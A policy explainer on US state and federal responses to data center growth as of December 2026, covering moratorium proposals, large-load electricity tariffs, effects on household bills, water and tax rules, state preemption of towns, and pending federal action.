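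Colorado Governor-elect Phil Weiser wants a bill regulating data centers to be among the first he signs. He hasn't promised a moratorium, and he sees data centers as a source of jobs in places like Pueblo, where coal plants are due to close. He is open to tax incentives there but doesn't want to force a data center on a town that opposes it. A deal could therefore combine statewide energy rules with incentives for former coal communities. It would resemble the merger that failed in 2026, but this time the governor would push for it from the start of the session.

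Virginia lawmakers have several moratorium bills ready for the session that begins on January 13, according to Henrico Citizen's *Data center moratorium bills stack up ahead of Virginia legislative session*. One proposal would last three years. A statewide moratorium would avoid the legal doubts about Loudoun County's pause.

But Virginia has more to lose from a long halt than almost any other state, and in June MultiState cited it as an example of a state still courting the industry. Lawmakers will also have very little time in 2027 to agree on a three-year halt to one of the state's largest industries, because Virginia's sessions in odd-numbered years usually last about 46 days.

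### Washington, Pennsylvania and Maryland

Some Democratic governors want strict rules without a moratorium. On November 30, Governor Bob Ferguson of Washington said he wanted the state to adopt the most comprehensive data center regulations in the country. *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium* (Sundberg, 2026) reports that Ferguson's next budget will end what he calls essentially the last tax break for data centers, saving $25 million a year. Lawmakers ended another in 2026, worth about $50 million. Together, the two are worth far less than the nearly $200 million in tax breaks that the environmental justice group Front and Centered found for 2025. The governor's office did not explain the gap.

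The planned legislation resembles House Bill 2515, which died in the state Senate in 2026 after intense lobbying by companies including Amazon and Microsoft. Sponsors want developers to cover their own electricity costs, report their power and water use, and stop signing nondisclosure agreements with public agencies. A coalition of environmental and economic justice groups also wants a three-year moratorium on all new construction. Their demand could help Ferguson, because companies that fear a moratorium may fight his bill less hard. The legislature meets from January 11 to late April.

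In August, Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro signed an executive order to rein in data center development, a year after celebrating a $20 billion Amazon project. WHYY's *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs wide-ranging executive order reining in data center development* (2026) describes the order as stopping short of a moratorium, but according to AJC, its requirements effectively block new projects that face local opposition. The state may therefore give more weight to a Pennsylvania town's objections, even though the town gained no new zoning power. Crowley in Wisconsin has also said communities should decide whether they get a data center.

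In Maryland, Governor Wes Moore once wanted to "supercharge" data center development but now proposes more safeguards (Willis and Wintrode, 2026, *Moore wanted to ‘supercharge’ Maryland data centers. Now he’s changing course*). He is trying to satisfy environmental and community groups without losing the support of unions that want the construction work.

### State plans at a glance

| State | Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Next date |
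|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | Pause during a state environmental review; tax repeal; ban on nondisclosure agreements | Governor-elect called for a pause; Democratic leaders oppose a moratorium | January 4: governor and legislature take office |
| Ohio | Conditional moratorium | Promised; Republicans hold both chambers | January 11: Acton takes office |
| Georgia | Pause on all new construction | Promised; chambers appear to be split | January 11: legislature convenes |
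| Michigan | Pause | Governor-elect in favor; Democrats control both chambers | January 13: legislature convenes |
| New Mexico | Moratorium | Governor-elect in favor; Democrats control both chambers | January 19: legislature convenes |
| Maine | Moratorium bill | Vetoed in April 2026; would have to pass again | January 6: new governor takes office |
| New Hampshire | Pause in the state budget | Proposed by the Republican governor | February 15: budget due |
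| Iowa | None chosen yet | State's role under discussion | January 11: legislature convenes |
| Utah | Executive order with new restrictions | Issued | January 19: legislature convenes |
| Illinois | POWER Act | Stalled after the veto session | January 13: current legislature ends |
| Colorado | Rival bills: moratorium, energy rules, tax incentives | Being drafted; at least 18 local moratoriums | January 11: legislature convenes |
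| Virginia | Moratorium bills, one for three years | Awaiting the new session | January 13: legislature convenes |
| Washington | Regulation and an end to tax breaks | Governor in favor; bill not final | January 11: legislature convenes |
| Pennsylvania | Executive order restricting projects | Signed in August | January 5: legislature convenes |
| Maryland | New safeguards | Proposed by the governor | January 13: legislature convenes |

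## What can a state require instead of a moratorium?

Twenty of the 34 governors elected in November had asked for conditions on data centers instead of a ban or moratorium. The best developed of these conditions makes a data center pay for the power lines built to serve it, even if it later uses less electricity than planned. That protects households from the cost of those lines, but it does little about the wholesale price of power, which is probably a larger cost.

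### How new lines and plants reach household bills

A utility that builds a line or substation recovers the cost from customers over decades, with interest and a profit. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models the lines Texas would need for its announced data centers and converts the $32.4 billion construction cost into an annual charge of about $2.7 billion, or 8.4%. At that rate, a $100 million line costs customers $8.4 million a year. Regulators divide the cost among groups of customers, often by how much power each group uses when demand is highest. The households' share becomes part of their price per kilowatt-hour (kWh).

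If a campus uses less power than it reserved, or never opens, the line still costs $8.4 million a year, and other customers pay whatever the campus does not.

The cost of power plants reaches customers' bills in two ways. In Georgia, the main utility owns plants and recovers their cost much as it does for lines. In Ohio and most of Texas, separate companies own the plants and sell power at market prices. When data centers add demand faster than companies add plants, the market price rises for every buyer, including the suppliers that serve households. A household with a fixed-price contract may not see the increase until it renews.

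### AEP Ohio's tariff

A large-load tariff is a set of rates and contract terms for very large customers. In July 2025, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) adopted one for the utility AEP Ohio and told the company to lift its moratorium on new data center connections. The terms came from a settlement between AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and others, according to PUCO (2025). Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta wanted different terms, which would have shifted more costs onto households, according to the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026).

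The tariff applies to new data centers and expansions of 25 MW or more. Each month the customer pays for a minimum amount of capacity, whether or not it uses that much. People often describe the minimum as 85% of what the customer reserved, but the formula in AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* is easier on smaller campuses:

| Capacity reserved | Minimum capacity billed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | 36.25 MW | 72.5% |
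| 100 MW | 82.5 MW | 82.5% |
| 200 MW | 170 MW | 85% |

A campus that reserves 200 MW and uses 100 MW therefore pays for 170 MW. Under the old tariff, which had a 65% minimum according to Vorys, it would have paid for 130 MW. If the campus needed its own $100 million line, and charges for the full 200 MW exactly covered the line's cost, other customers would pay $1.3 million a year instead of $2.9 million under the old tariff. This is only an illustration, because real charges average costs over the whole system.

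The contract lasts for a build-up period of up to four years, when the minimum can be lower, plus another eight years. What happens if the campus closes early depends on when it closes:

- **Before it gets power:** a developer that cancels, or delays by more than a year, repays all the construction costs.
- **During the contract:** the company keeps paying the minimum. It can buy its way out only after the fifth year at full capacity, for three years of minimum charges. With a four-year build-up, that is after year nine of 12, so leaving costs about as much as staying.
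- **In bankruptcy:** AEP Ohio holds collateral worth half of the minimum charges for the whole term, unless the company had strong credit and plenty of cash. If a campus failed after two years, at least a third of the charges could be uncovered.
- **After the contract:** the company can leave with three years' notice, although the line may last for decades.

In the last two cases, other customers pay the rest if PUCO lets AEP Ohio recover it through higher rates. Otherwise, the utility's shareholders pay.

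The tariff also discourages speculative requests for data center connections. Those in AEP Ohio's territory fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW after it took effect. But the tariff has not stopped large projects. Howland (2026), in *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*, reports that the parent company's contracted large loads across all its states rose 22% to 84 GW by October, mainly because of a 10.4 GW data center that the developer SB Energy plans in Ohio.

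Manufacturers dislike the tariff. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) cites the association's own expert witness, who testified that the tariff could cost customers billions of dollars more. The association backed the technology companies' rival settlement, but it makes a reasonable point that guaranteed payments make building safer for a utility, which earns its profit by building. If AEP Ohio builds more than its customers need, the tariff covers only part of the excess.

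Ordinary customers' bills can also rise for other reasons. In April 2026, PUCO added a minimum monthly customer charge for new data centers and, in the same decision, let AEP Ohio collect $11 million more for local distribution, according to WYSU's *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes* (2026).

Other states have gone further than Ohio. A 2025 Oregon law requires a separate class of rates for data centers. Virginia's commission approved a separate class for Dominion customers of 25 MW or more, with the 14-year contracts that EPRI describes in Dominion's proposal. From January 2027, those customers must pay for at least 85% of the line capacity they reserve and 60% of the generating capacity. AEP Ohio's minimum covers only the wires, because its customers buy their energy from other companies.

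### Have data centers raised household bills?

Until about 2024, data centers seem to have had little effect on most household bills and may have lowered them. Since then, they have substantially raised costs in PJM, the grid that includes Ohio and Virginia.

The study most favorable to the industry is Watten, Bistline and Blanford's *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026). They estimate that a 10% increase in a state's data center capacity lowered residential rates by about 0.4%, and that growth from 2019 to 2024 cut the average customer's rates by 6%. They reason that much of the grid's cost is fixed, so a big new customer can spread it over more kilowatt-hours. This works as long as the grid has room or can add capacity cheaply.

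Developers look for cheap power, so a simple comparison of states would be misleading. The researchers instead predicted each state's data center growth from the length of the interstate highways planned there in 1947. They argue that, after accounting for population and economic output, highway length affects power prices only through data centers. That assumption is hard to verify, and the statistical link between highways and data centers is fairly weak, though the result passes a test designed for weak links. Two of the researchers work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which gets much of its funding from utilities. The researchers warn that supply shortages could reverse the effect.

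Other studies find small effects in either direction:

- Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in October 2025 that growth in demand went along with lower rates, as Latitude Media reports. Aging lines and extreme weather contributed much more to rising bills.
- E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) notes that a more recent Berkeley study found a similar pattern everywhere except PJM. The consultancy also cites a Georgia Tech paper that found a small average increase after a county's first data center opened.
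- A University of Southern California study found that residential prices were 0.62% higher when a utility's data center capacity doubled, or less than $1 a month for a typical household. NCEA's *Rising Electricity Rates*, a think-tank brief co-written by one of the study's authors, says the effect appeared mainly at cooperatives and city-owned utilities. Cooperatives serve many rural areas, so the national average may understate the effect on households near a new rural campus.

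These studies mostly cover years when the grid had spare capacity. PJM has nearly run out of it, and the price of reserving power plants for future years has jumped. The market monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the cost of PJM's last four capacity auctions to data centers, according to Utility Dive. Households are paying for demand that may never arrive, because $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion linked to data centers in the December 2025 auction was for ones not yet built, according to a second Utility Dive report.

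After the July 2026 auction, the monitor's president, Joe Bowring, put the data centers' share at $6.3 billion. He told Industrial Info Resources that this was "a cost being imposed on all customers in the PJM footprint". That is about $94 a year for each of PJM's 67 million residents, although businesses pay much of it directly.

Forecasters also expect electricity costs to rise in the rest of the country. Goldman Sachs expects the AI buildout to raise them by 6% between 2026 and 2027 and another 3% by 2028, according to Fortune (2026). In Texas, Zhou and colleagues estimate that connecting all 371 announced projects (38.9 GW) by 2030 would add 1.64 cents per kWh to residential costs in summer. A household using 1,000 kWh a month would pay about $16 more each summer month.

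The Texas estimate is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on which year's weather the model uses, and a different way of pricing shortages gives higher figures in most years. Developers also won't build everything they announce, but if they built only half, the wholesale part of the increase in the model would still be 0.71 cents, down from 1.12.

The wholesale price accounts for 68% of the 1.64-cent increase, and new transmission lines for 32%. Even a tariff that made data centers pay for every new line would leave households paying about two-thirds of the increase.

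To reduce that part, states have to get more power plants built or make data centers secure their own supply. The rating agency Moody's noted that other American power markets, unlike PJM, require large new customers to sign direct supply contracts that pay for new plants over time (Fortune, July 2026). In Zhou and colleagues' model, allowing new gas plants beside the data centers cut the increase from 1.64 to 0.92 cents. The neighbors would then have to live with the plant's noise and fumes, as Vantage's neighbors do in Loudoun County.

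Ohio has dealt with one small part of the wholesale problem. Since August 2026, a data center that wants AEP Ohio's default power supply must give 180 days' notice, and the utility must buy that power separately and charge the data center the full cost (PUCO, 2026). This keeps a large customer that joins suddenly from driving up the price of the default supply that many households use, but it doesn't change the PJM prices that every supplier pays.

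### Texas's Senate Bill 6

Texas passed its main law on large loads, Senate Bill 6, in June 2025. It applies to new customers of 75 MW or more on the ERCOT grid, and the state's utility commission can lower the threshold. A developer must pay at least $100,000 for the first grid study, show that it controls the site, and provide financial security. It must also disclose any similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one.

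The law also affects who loses power first in a shortage. A large customer that connects after 2025 can't get service until its utility is able to cut it off during rotating outages, though some critical industrial sites are exempt. In an energy emergency, ERCOT can also have large data centers switch to backup generators or use less power.

The law hasn't reduced the number of requests so far, and ERCOT's queue more than doubled between late 2025 and August 2026. One reason is that the study fee is small compared with the cost of a data center. A 300 MW campus can cost $3 billion or more, about 30,000 times the minimum fee. Larger deposits should deter more developers. The disclosure rule lets officials identify duplicate requests but doesn't forbid them, and it doesn't cover a developer's requests in other states.

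It is not yet clear how well the Texas law works, because Greg Abbott's August pause stopped Batch Zero, ERCOT's first group study of large projects.

Senate Bill 6 also required the commission to review how Texas divides transmission costs and to make any changes by the end of 2026. This is one of the law's less noticed provisions, but it could matter most for bills. Texas divides these costs by how much power customers use when the grid peaks in each month from June to September. A data center that predicts those four peaks and briefly switches to its own generators can avoid most of the charge. In Zhou and colleagues' main case, data centers pay about 30% of the cost of the new lines. If their demand at the peaks didn't count at all, the increase for households would rise from 1.64 to 1.87 cents.

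Neither a new formula nor emergency cuts would lower wholesale prices on an ordinary day. Senate Bill 6 also does not give counties grounds to refuse a data center campus.

### Water

The easiest water rule for a state to write is one that requires each data center to report how much water it uses, from which source, and what type of cooling it has. Abbott asked for such figures in his audit, but only as projections, and a yearly report of metered use would be far more reliable. Reporting doesn't reduce water use, but it would help officials in places like Hood County judge the next proposal.

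States can also limit water use or review the largest users. Minnesota's 2025 data center law requires the state's natural resources department to evaluate a project early if it would use more than 100 million gallons a year, about 274,000 a day. A yearly limit can fail to prevent shortages on hot days, when data centers need the most cooling and rivers and wells are often low. A daily limit in summer would protect a small town better.

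A strict limit on water makes a data center use more electricity. Removing heat by evaporating water uses little electricity, but it takes about 1.5 liters of water for each kilowatt-hour of heat. A 100 MW data center cooled entirely this way would evaporate more than 900,000 gallons a day. Most need less, because they can use outside air in cool weather. A closed system circulates the same water and releases heat through fans and chillers. It needs very little new water, but it draws more power, especially on hot afternoons when the grid is most strained.

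Comanche Circle's developer gave 50,000 gallons of water a day as the upper limit for its three Texas projects. Evaporating that much would remove the heat from only about 5 MW of computers, so the developer must be relying almost entirely on closed cooling systems. That figure may well be right, but then the state should ask how much extra power the cooling will need. Power plants may also use water to generate that power, sometimes in another county.

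A single statewide limit on water for cooling can't suit every place. In dry West Texas a limit is probably worth the extra electricity that cooling with less water requires, while a city with plenty of recycled wastewater and a crowded grid might prefer evaporative cooling.

### Tax exemptions

A sales tax exemption for data centers covers servers, cooling equipment and often electricity. Companies usually qualify by investing a minimum amount and creating a few jobs. In Texas, a project that invests $500 million, creates 40 jobs and meets some size requirements can avoid the state's 6.25% sales tax for 20 years. On $1 billion of servers, that saves $62.5 million, or about $1.6 million for each of the 40 required jobs. Operators replace servers every few years, so they can avoid the tax again on each new set.

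The cost can therefore grow much faster than lawmakers expect. Texas first estimated that its exemption would cost about $130 million in fiscal 2025, then raised the figure to $1 billion. Virginia's exemption cost about $1.6 billion that year.

Most states that have acted have paused or narrowed their tax exemptions for data centers. Arizona, Illinois and Ohio have paused new exemptions, and Washington has ended one of its tax breaks. Minnesota stopped exempting electricity in 2025 but extended the exemption for equipment to 35 years.

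Supporters argue that without the exemption, companies would build elsewhere and the state would collect nothing. In 2019, Virginia's legislative auditors estimated that 90% of the investment by exempt companies would not have come to the state without the exemption. That estimate is probably too high for today, because the wait for electricity now limits where companies can build. A company that needs power soon may accept a higher tax bill to get it.

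Repealing a tax exemption raises money for the state, but the host town and the data center's neighbors benefit only if lawmakers share it. Companies that already qualified may also keep their exemptions for years. Paying full tax also doesn't reduce how much water and power a data center uses.

### Nondisclosure agreements and community benefits

Developers often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements before revealing who is behind a project. They have a legitimate reason, since landowners raise their prices when they hear that a technology company is buying. But the agreements can last until the public hearing, when officials may have spent months on the plan and residents have only a few weeks to respond.

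A state can forbid public bodies to sign nondisclosure agreements with developers, or make the agreements expire when the developer files an application. Expiration protects the company while it buys land and still gives residents the facts before a vote. Neither rule prevents a developer from using a code name or a shell company, or from sharing less with officials who can't promise secrecy. A state also needs to check its public records law, which may let agencies withhold information as a trade secret. Disclosure also doesn't give residents a way to stop a campus, and in a Texas county without zoning power they could have none.

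A community benefit agreement is a contract in which the developer makes promises such as noise limits, local hiring, or money for schools. The town or a residents' group can enforce it in court if the terms are specific enough. A town's bargaining power depends on whether it can refuse the project. A council that has to approve a rezoning can ask for a lot, but if zoning already allows data centers by right, the developer has little reason to sign. A state can give weaker towns more bargaining power by requiring an agreement, as the Illinois POWER Act would.

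Even a generous agreement covers only its parties. A neighboring town shares the grid and perhaps the river, but gets none of the money.

### What the companies offer

Technology companies have made several offers of their own. In January 2026, OpenAI pledged that its Stargate data centers wouldn't raise electricity prices for nearby residents, following a similar promise by Microsoft, according to Semafor's *OpenAI vows not to increase consumers’ energy prices* (2026). OpenAI's *Stargate Community* adds that partners will spend at least $175 million on local infrastructure and water restoration in Wisconsin. In March, seven large technology companies signed a White House pledge to protect ratepayers. After Abbott ordered his audit, OpenAI (2026) wrote to him on August 7 that it was committed to keeping its projects' costs off household and small-business bills.

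OpenAI's most recent offer, *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure* (November 5), has two parts. The National Community Compact contains commitments to the places where OpenAI builds, and the Compute Campus Policy Blueprint proposes rules for lawmakers. OpenAI says in the announcement that host communities should have a clear say. Supporting regulation is also in the company's interest, because predictable rules would be much better for it than a halt.

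A pledge not to raise electricity prices is hard to check. Even if a company pays for the substation and lines that serve it, its demand can push up the wholesale price for everyone. Household bills don't list that increase separately, so residents couldn't prove that OpenAI had broken its promise.

It may also be unclear who has to keep the promise. SB Energy will build, own and operate a campus in Ohio and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years, according to OpenAI. Further development there will need new power plants, including gas plants, and new transmission lines. OpenAI's commitments bind SB Energy only if the lease or another contract includes them.

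Direct payments to households have been small so far. In Ohio, five data center companies gave $8.4 million to help AEP Ohio customers with their bills. *Few Ohioans facing higher electric bills will benefit* (Shillcock, 2026) reports that this is enough for about 21,000 people, while the utility has about 1.5 million customers.

States can make the stronger promises binding by writing them into tariffs, permits or tax agreements that apply to whoever owns the campus. Any data center of 25 MW or more that signs up with AEP Ohio today must pay the utility's minimum charges, whatever its tenant has pledged. No state has yet found an equally simple way to make a data center pay for its effect on the wholesale price of electricity.

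## Can a state overrule its towns, and can Washington overrule the states?

A state legislature can usually overrule its towns on data centers, because towns get their powers from the state. The federal government has no such general power over the states. No current federal law requires a state to approve a data center. President Trump wants more data centers built, but he would need Congress to pass a law requiring states to approve them.

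### How states overrule or protect their towns

A state legislature can forbid towns to restrict data centers, require developers to get local consent, or give the decision to a state board.

Once West Virginia's Department of Commerce has certified a data center project, counties and cities can't apply their zoning, noise or lighting rules to it, or require local building permits and inspections. The law took effect on July 11, 2025, according to The Intelligencer's *Site certification rules released for West Virginia's new data center microgrid law* (2025), and State of West Virginia's *High Impact Data Center Program* (2025) puts the threshold for a high impact data center at 90 MW. The company must still follow the state building code and pay property tax at the usual rate, under West Virginia Legislature's *Authority to assist certified microgrid district projects*. But most of the tax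 revenue from data centers goes to the state, MultiState reports, so a town that loses its power to refuse a campus also gets less money from it.

The law could matter a great deal in Tucker County, where a Virginia company has proposed a data center near the towns of Thomas and Davis. The site could cover 10,000 acres and include a 1,000 MW power plant, according to Conservation West Virginia, an advocacy group that opposes the law. If the state certifies the project, neither town can use a noise ordinance against it.

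Many states have boards that decide where power plants go. In Ohio, a state board rules on plants of 50 MW or more, and once the board has issued a certificate, towns can't require a separate approval. A data center campus with its own gas plant could therefore need approval from the town for its buildings and from the state for the plant. West Virginia's certification is the nearest equivalent for data centers themselves, although the department that certifies projects must also help developers build them.

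Florida and South Dakota have confirmed local power instead. Florida's Senate Bill 484, in force since July 1, 2026, gives local governments express authority over data centers of 50 MW or more, according to Compute Law Blog's *Florida zoning and land use for AI data centers*. Regional water districts must also check a project against local zoning before they issue a water permit, so one that breaks those rules may have trouble getting water. South Dakota rejected a moratorium and passed a "Data Center Bill of Rights" that lets local governments regulate or block projects, according to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner.

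A state can also influence towns without overruling them. In Georgia, local governments can't approve a large project while a state department is reviewing it, but the department can't reject the project. In April 2026, the Pennsylvania House passed a bill that would give towns an optional model zoning ordinance for data centers. Development Docket (2026) reports that Food & Water Watch warned developers could still cite the model in court as evidence of what is "reasonable". If judges agreed, towns would find stricter rules harder to defend.

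### Why preemption worked for housing

On September 1, 2026, Christian Britschgi argued in the libertarian magazine Reason that state preemption is unlikely to rescue data centers. It has worked fairly well for housing, he writes, because town councils have strong reasons to oppose new homes while state lawmakers are more inclined to support growth. State laws have allowed more backyard homes and more apartments on former commercial land, even in places that resisted them. But states and towns are both tightening rules on data centers, because large majorities now oppose the projects.

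Electricity costs help explain the difference. A new apartment building may annoy its neighbors, but few people elsewhere in the state have a reason to object. A data center can raise electricity bills far from its site, so a state lawmaker who overrules one town may anger voters in many others.

The timing of West Virginia's preemption law fits Britschgi's argument, even though the law itself looks like a counterexample. The governor signed it in April 2025, when most Americans had little interest in data centers and polls showed an even split among those with an opinion. Attempts to restore local control in early 2026 were a better test of whether preemption could survive opposition. The president of the state Senate had said some members wanted the change, and the governor opposed reopening the law. Lawmakers had rejected the attempts by late February, according to a headline in Local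 Solutions Support Center's *West Virginians asked for more local control over data centers* (2026). This shows that preemption can survive opposition once it is law, though lawmakers made that decision before the surge of local moratoriums in June. Passing a new law of this kind would be much harder today.

Older limits on local power also help developers, and lawmakers don't have to cast an unpopular vote to keep them. Most Texas counties, for example, can't zone. In Virginia, officials must consider each application on its merits, according to a Loudoun County web page that MultiState cited in January. A developer could therefore challenge the county's pause.

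Data centers don't fit the usual politics of preemption well either. Since 2010, Republican legislatures have often overruled Democratic cities on matters such as plastic bags and discrimination, as E&E News' *Capital control* describes. But many of the places fighting data centers are rural and conservative. If Republican lawmakers in Texas overruled Hood County, they would be overruling many of their own voters.

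State halts can also overrule towns that want data centers, as in Umatilla, Oregon. It is easier for a state to limit data centers than to add them, because it can stop a project by withholding just one of the approvals the project needs.

### What federal law covers

Federal law affects data centers mainly through the electric grid, air pollution rules and the use of federal land. None of these lets a federal agency simply cancel a state moratorium.

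The Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. It leaves retail sales and the location of power plants to the states. A data center involves both federal and state authority. Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* (2026) describes grid connections as under FERC's authority but data centers as retail customers under state authority.

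The Clean Air Act sets national minimum standards, and states run most of the permit programs and can generally adopt stricter rules. If a state stopped issuing permits that the act requires, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could declare the state's program deficient and eventually take it over. That would probably take well over a year, by which time the current halts in New York and Oregon should have ended. After a takeover, the EPA could issue air permits, but it couldn't grant zoning approval or water rights.

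The federal government can lease its own land to data center companies. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for AI data centers. A developer on federal land can avoid most local zoning but usually still needs a state air permit.

### FERC's next decision

The latest step at FERC came on November 16, when grid operators filed new rules for connecting large customers. They were answering the orders that the commission issued in June. Under section 206 of the Federal Power Act, FERC can replace a grid operator's rules if it finds them unjust or unreasonable. FERC told the operators to defend or change their rules in five areas:

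- how they handle applications and study their effects on the grid
- how they prevent the cost of new lines from shifting to other customers
- how they treat data centers that share a site with a power plant
- what service they offer to customers that can cut their demand when asked
- how they study new power plants close to large customers.

The original deadline was August 17, but operators could ask for up to 90 more days, according to McGuireWoods' *FERC Issues Section 206 Show Cause Orders*. That extension explains the November filings. Five operators have proposed changes, according to Patel's *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (2026). Besides PJM's plan for a single one-year study, the proposals include rules for flexible demand and for customers that bring their own generating capacity, Howland reports. FERC still has to decide whether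 to accept them.

FERC chose separate orders over a national rule partly because they were faster. Energy analysts told Bloomberg Law that the orders also protected the commission, for now, from lawsuits over its authority. FERC could still issue a national rule, because it left the docket for one open. Commissioner David LaCerte warned in June that FERC would dictate solutions if the grid operators failed to fix the problems, according to *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026).

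So far, though, FERC has been careful about state authority. When it rejected most of PJM's plan in October, it left the question of cutting power to data centers during shortages largely to the states, according to *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists.

### What Trump has ordered

Trump has been one of the industry's strongest defenders. On August 31 he wrote that communities that reject data centers would "end up being backwards and poor", and added, "Let Data Reign." But his executive orders do much less to help a developer facing a state moratorium than his statements suggest. One from July 2025 aims to speed up federal permits, which doesn't help a project waiting on a state agency.

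A second order, from December 2025, targets state laws on AI. It calls for a draft federal law that would preempt them but is supposed to exempt state laws on data centers, according to The Regulatory Review. AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* points out that the draft can still include "generally applicable permitting reforms" for data centers. Congress could use such a reform to set a deadline for state permits, which would make a long freeze illegal.

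The same order tells federal agencies to identify funding they could withhold from states with "onerous AI laws". The Center for American Progress noted that this part has no exemption for data centers. The administration could therefore try to penalize New York for its moratorium, but it would first have to argue that a halt on permits for buildings is an AI law. The order also can't preempt state law by itself, because the president needs a statute to do that.

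As of early December, neither the federal government nor a developer appears to have sued over a state moratorium. The Texas freeze ended before a lawsuit could have progressed far, and New York exempted projects whose applications were already complete. A developer may also hesitate to sue an agency whose approval it will need later.

### How Congress could preempt a moratorium

Congress has limited state and local power over other kinds of infrastructure. The law firm Bracewell (2026) cites a Bloomberg Law article that gives gas pipelines and long-distance power lines as precedents. Under the Natural Gas Act, a company with a federal certificate can take the land it needs for an interstate pipeline, even if the state objects.

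The 1996 Telecommunications Act, which Britschgi mentions, is a milder model. It lets towns make decisions about cell towers, but they can't effectively prohibit mobile service or reject a tower over the environmental effects of its radio emissions if the emissions meet federal limits. A similar law for data centers could forbid outright bans while still letting states regulate noise and water.

Some Republicans want the opposite. In August, Representative Tom Barrett of Michigan published a bill that would forbid federal agencies to override state or local siting decisions on land the federal government doesn't own. The *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act* (2026) would change little now, because agencies generally lack that power. But it suggests a preemption bill would divide Trump's party.

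### The Ratepayer Protection Act

The data center bill that has advanced furthest in Congress, H.R. 9340, addresses electricity costs but not moratoriums. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, introduced it on June 18, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026). Broadband Breakfast reports that it would create a federal standard under which data centers with 100 MW of demand pay the full cost of the grid upgrades that serve them. State regulators would have to start considering the standard within a year and finish within two, but they could reject it.

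The House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2026) approved the bill 52 to 0 in July, and the full House passed it 417 to 3 in September. Republican Senator Jon Husted then asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, and Democrats objected, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026). On September 30 a motion to take up the bill failed 57 to 43, three votes short of the 60 it needed. Four Democrats voted for it: Maggie Hassan, Amy Klobuchar, Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock.

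Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) quotes Democratic leader Chuck Schumer as wanting data centers to cover their costs "by law, not by suggestion or hope or whim". Republican leader John Thune accused Democrats of denying his party a win before the election. Thune may have been partly right about the timing, but Democrats had raised Schumer's objection before the House vote. E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill* reports that Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the committee, called the bills before it a good start that didn't go far enough.

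The bill is weak partly for constitutional reasons. It would amend a 1978 law that makes state regulators consider certain federal standards. The Supreme Court upheld that law in *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982), largely because states only had to consider the standards. The court later ruled that Congress can't order states to adopt or administer a federal program. A mandatory version of the bill would probably have to impose the duty directly on data centers or utilities, which would involve the federal government more in retail rates.

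The bill would also add little in states that already have such rules. Office of Rep. Castor's *Ratepayer Protection Act Remarks* (2026) lists Virginia, Minnesota and Kansas among the states that were acting. The bill would matter more in states whose regulators have never examined the question. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

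### What the new majorities can pass

Democrats will control both chambers from January, but a law still needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If every member votes, two-thirds is 290 representatives and 67 senators. Most bills also need 60 votes to advance in the Senate.

Several Democratic proposals are much stricter than H.R. 9340. The descriptions below come mostly from Edwards.

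| Bill | Projects covered | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | New AI data centers | Halt construction nationwide |
| GRID Act | New data centers of 20 MW or more | Keep them from connecting to the grid |
| GRID Savings Act | Data centers of 150 MW or more | Make them cover the related grid costs |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Data centers of 100 MW or more | Make states consider charging them for grid upgrades |

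A national halt has almost no chance of surviving a veto. Data Center Watch found only 61 supporters of any ban or moratorium among 393 elected members of Congress. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects someone to propose a halt again but told Edwards it was unclear how much support the proposal would gain.

A law on costs is more realistic. Evans presents H.R. 9340 as writing Trump's ratepayer pledge into law, so Trump would find it awkward to veto. A mandatory version would show how many Republicans supported the bill only because it left the choice to states. Democrats could also attach data center rules to a spending bill that Trump needs, though he could demand something in return.

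The new majorities in Congress can block bills more easily than they can pass them. If they refuse to take up a bill preempting state moratoriums, Trump can't force a vote. States are therefore fairly safe from such a law until at least January 2029, when the next Congress takes office.

### Constitutional challenges

Even without a new federal law, a developer could challenge a state moratorium in court, possibly under the Constitution's Commerce Clause. Courts read the clause as limiting state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it too heavily. A data center in New York may serve customers nationwide, and a moratorium there can push projects and their costs into other states. If several large states adopted moratoriums at once, the burden on a national industry would be easier to show.

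But the current halts apply equally to companies from inside and outside the state, and courts rarely strike down such laws. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's standards for pork even though nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. A developer might instead cite a 1982 case in which the court stopped New Hampshire from reserving its hydroelectric power for its own residents. That comparison is also imperfect, because a moratorium on data centers doesn't stop anyone from selling power across state lines.

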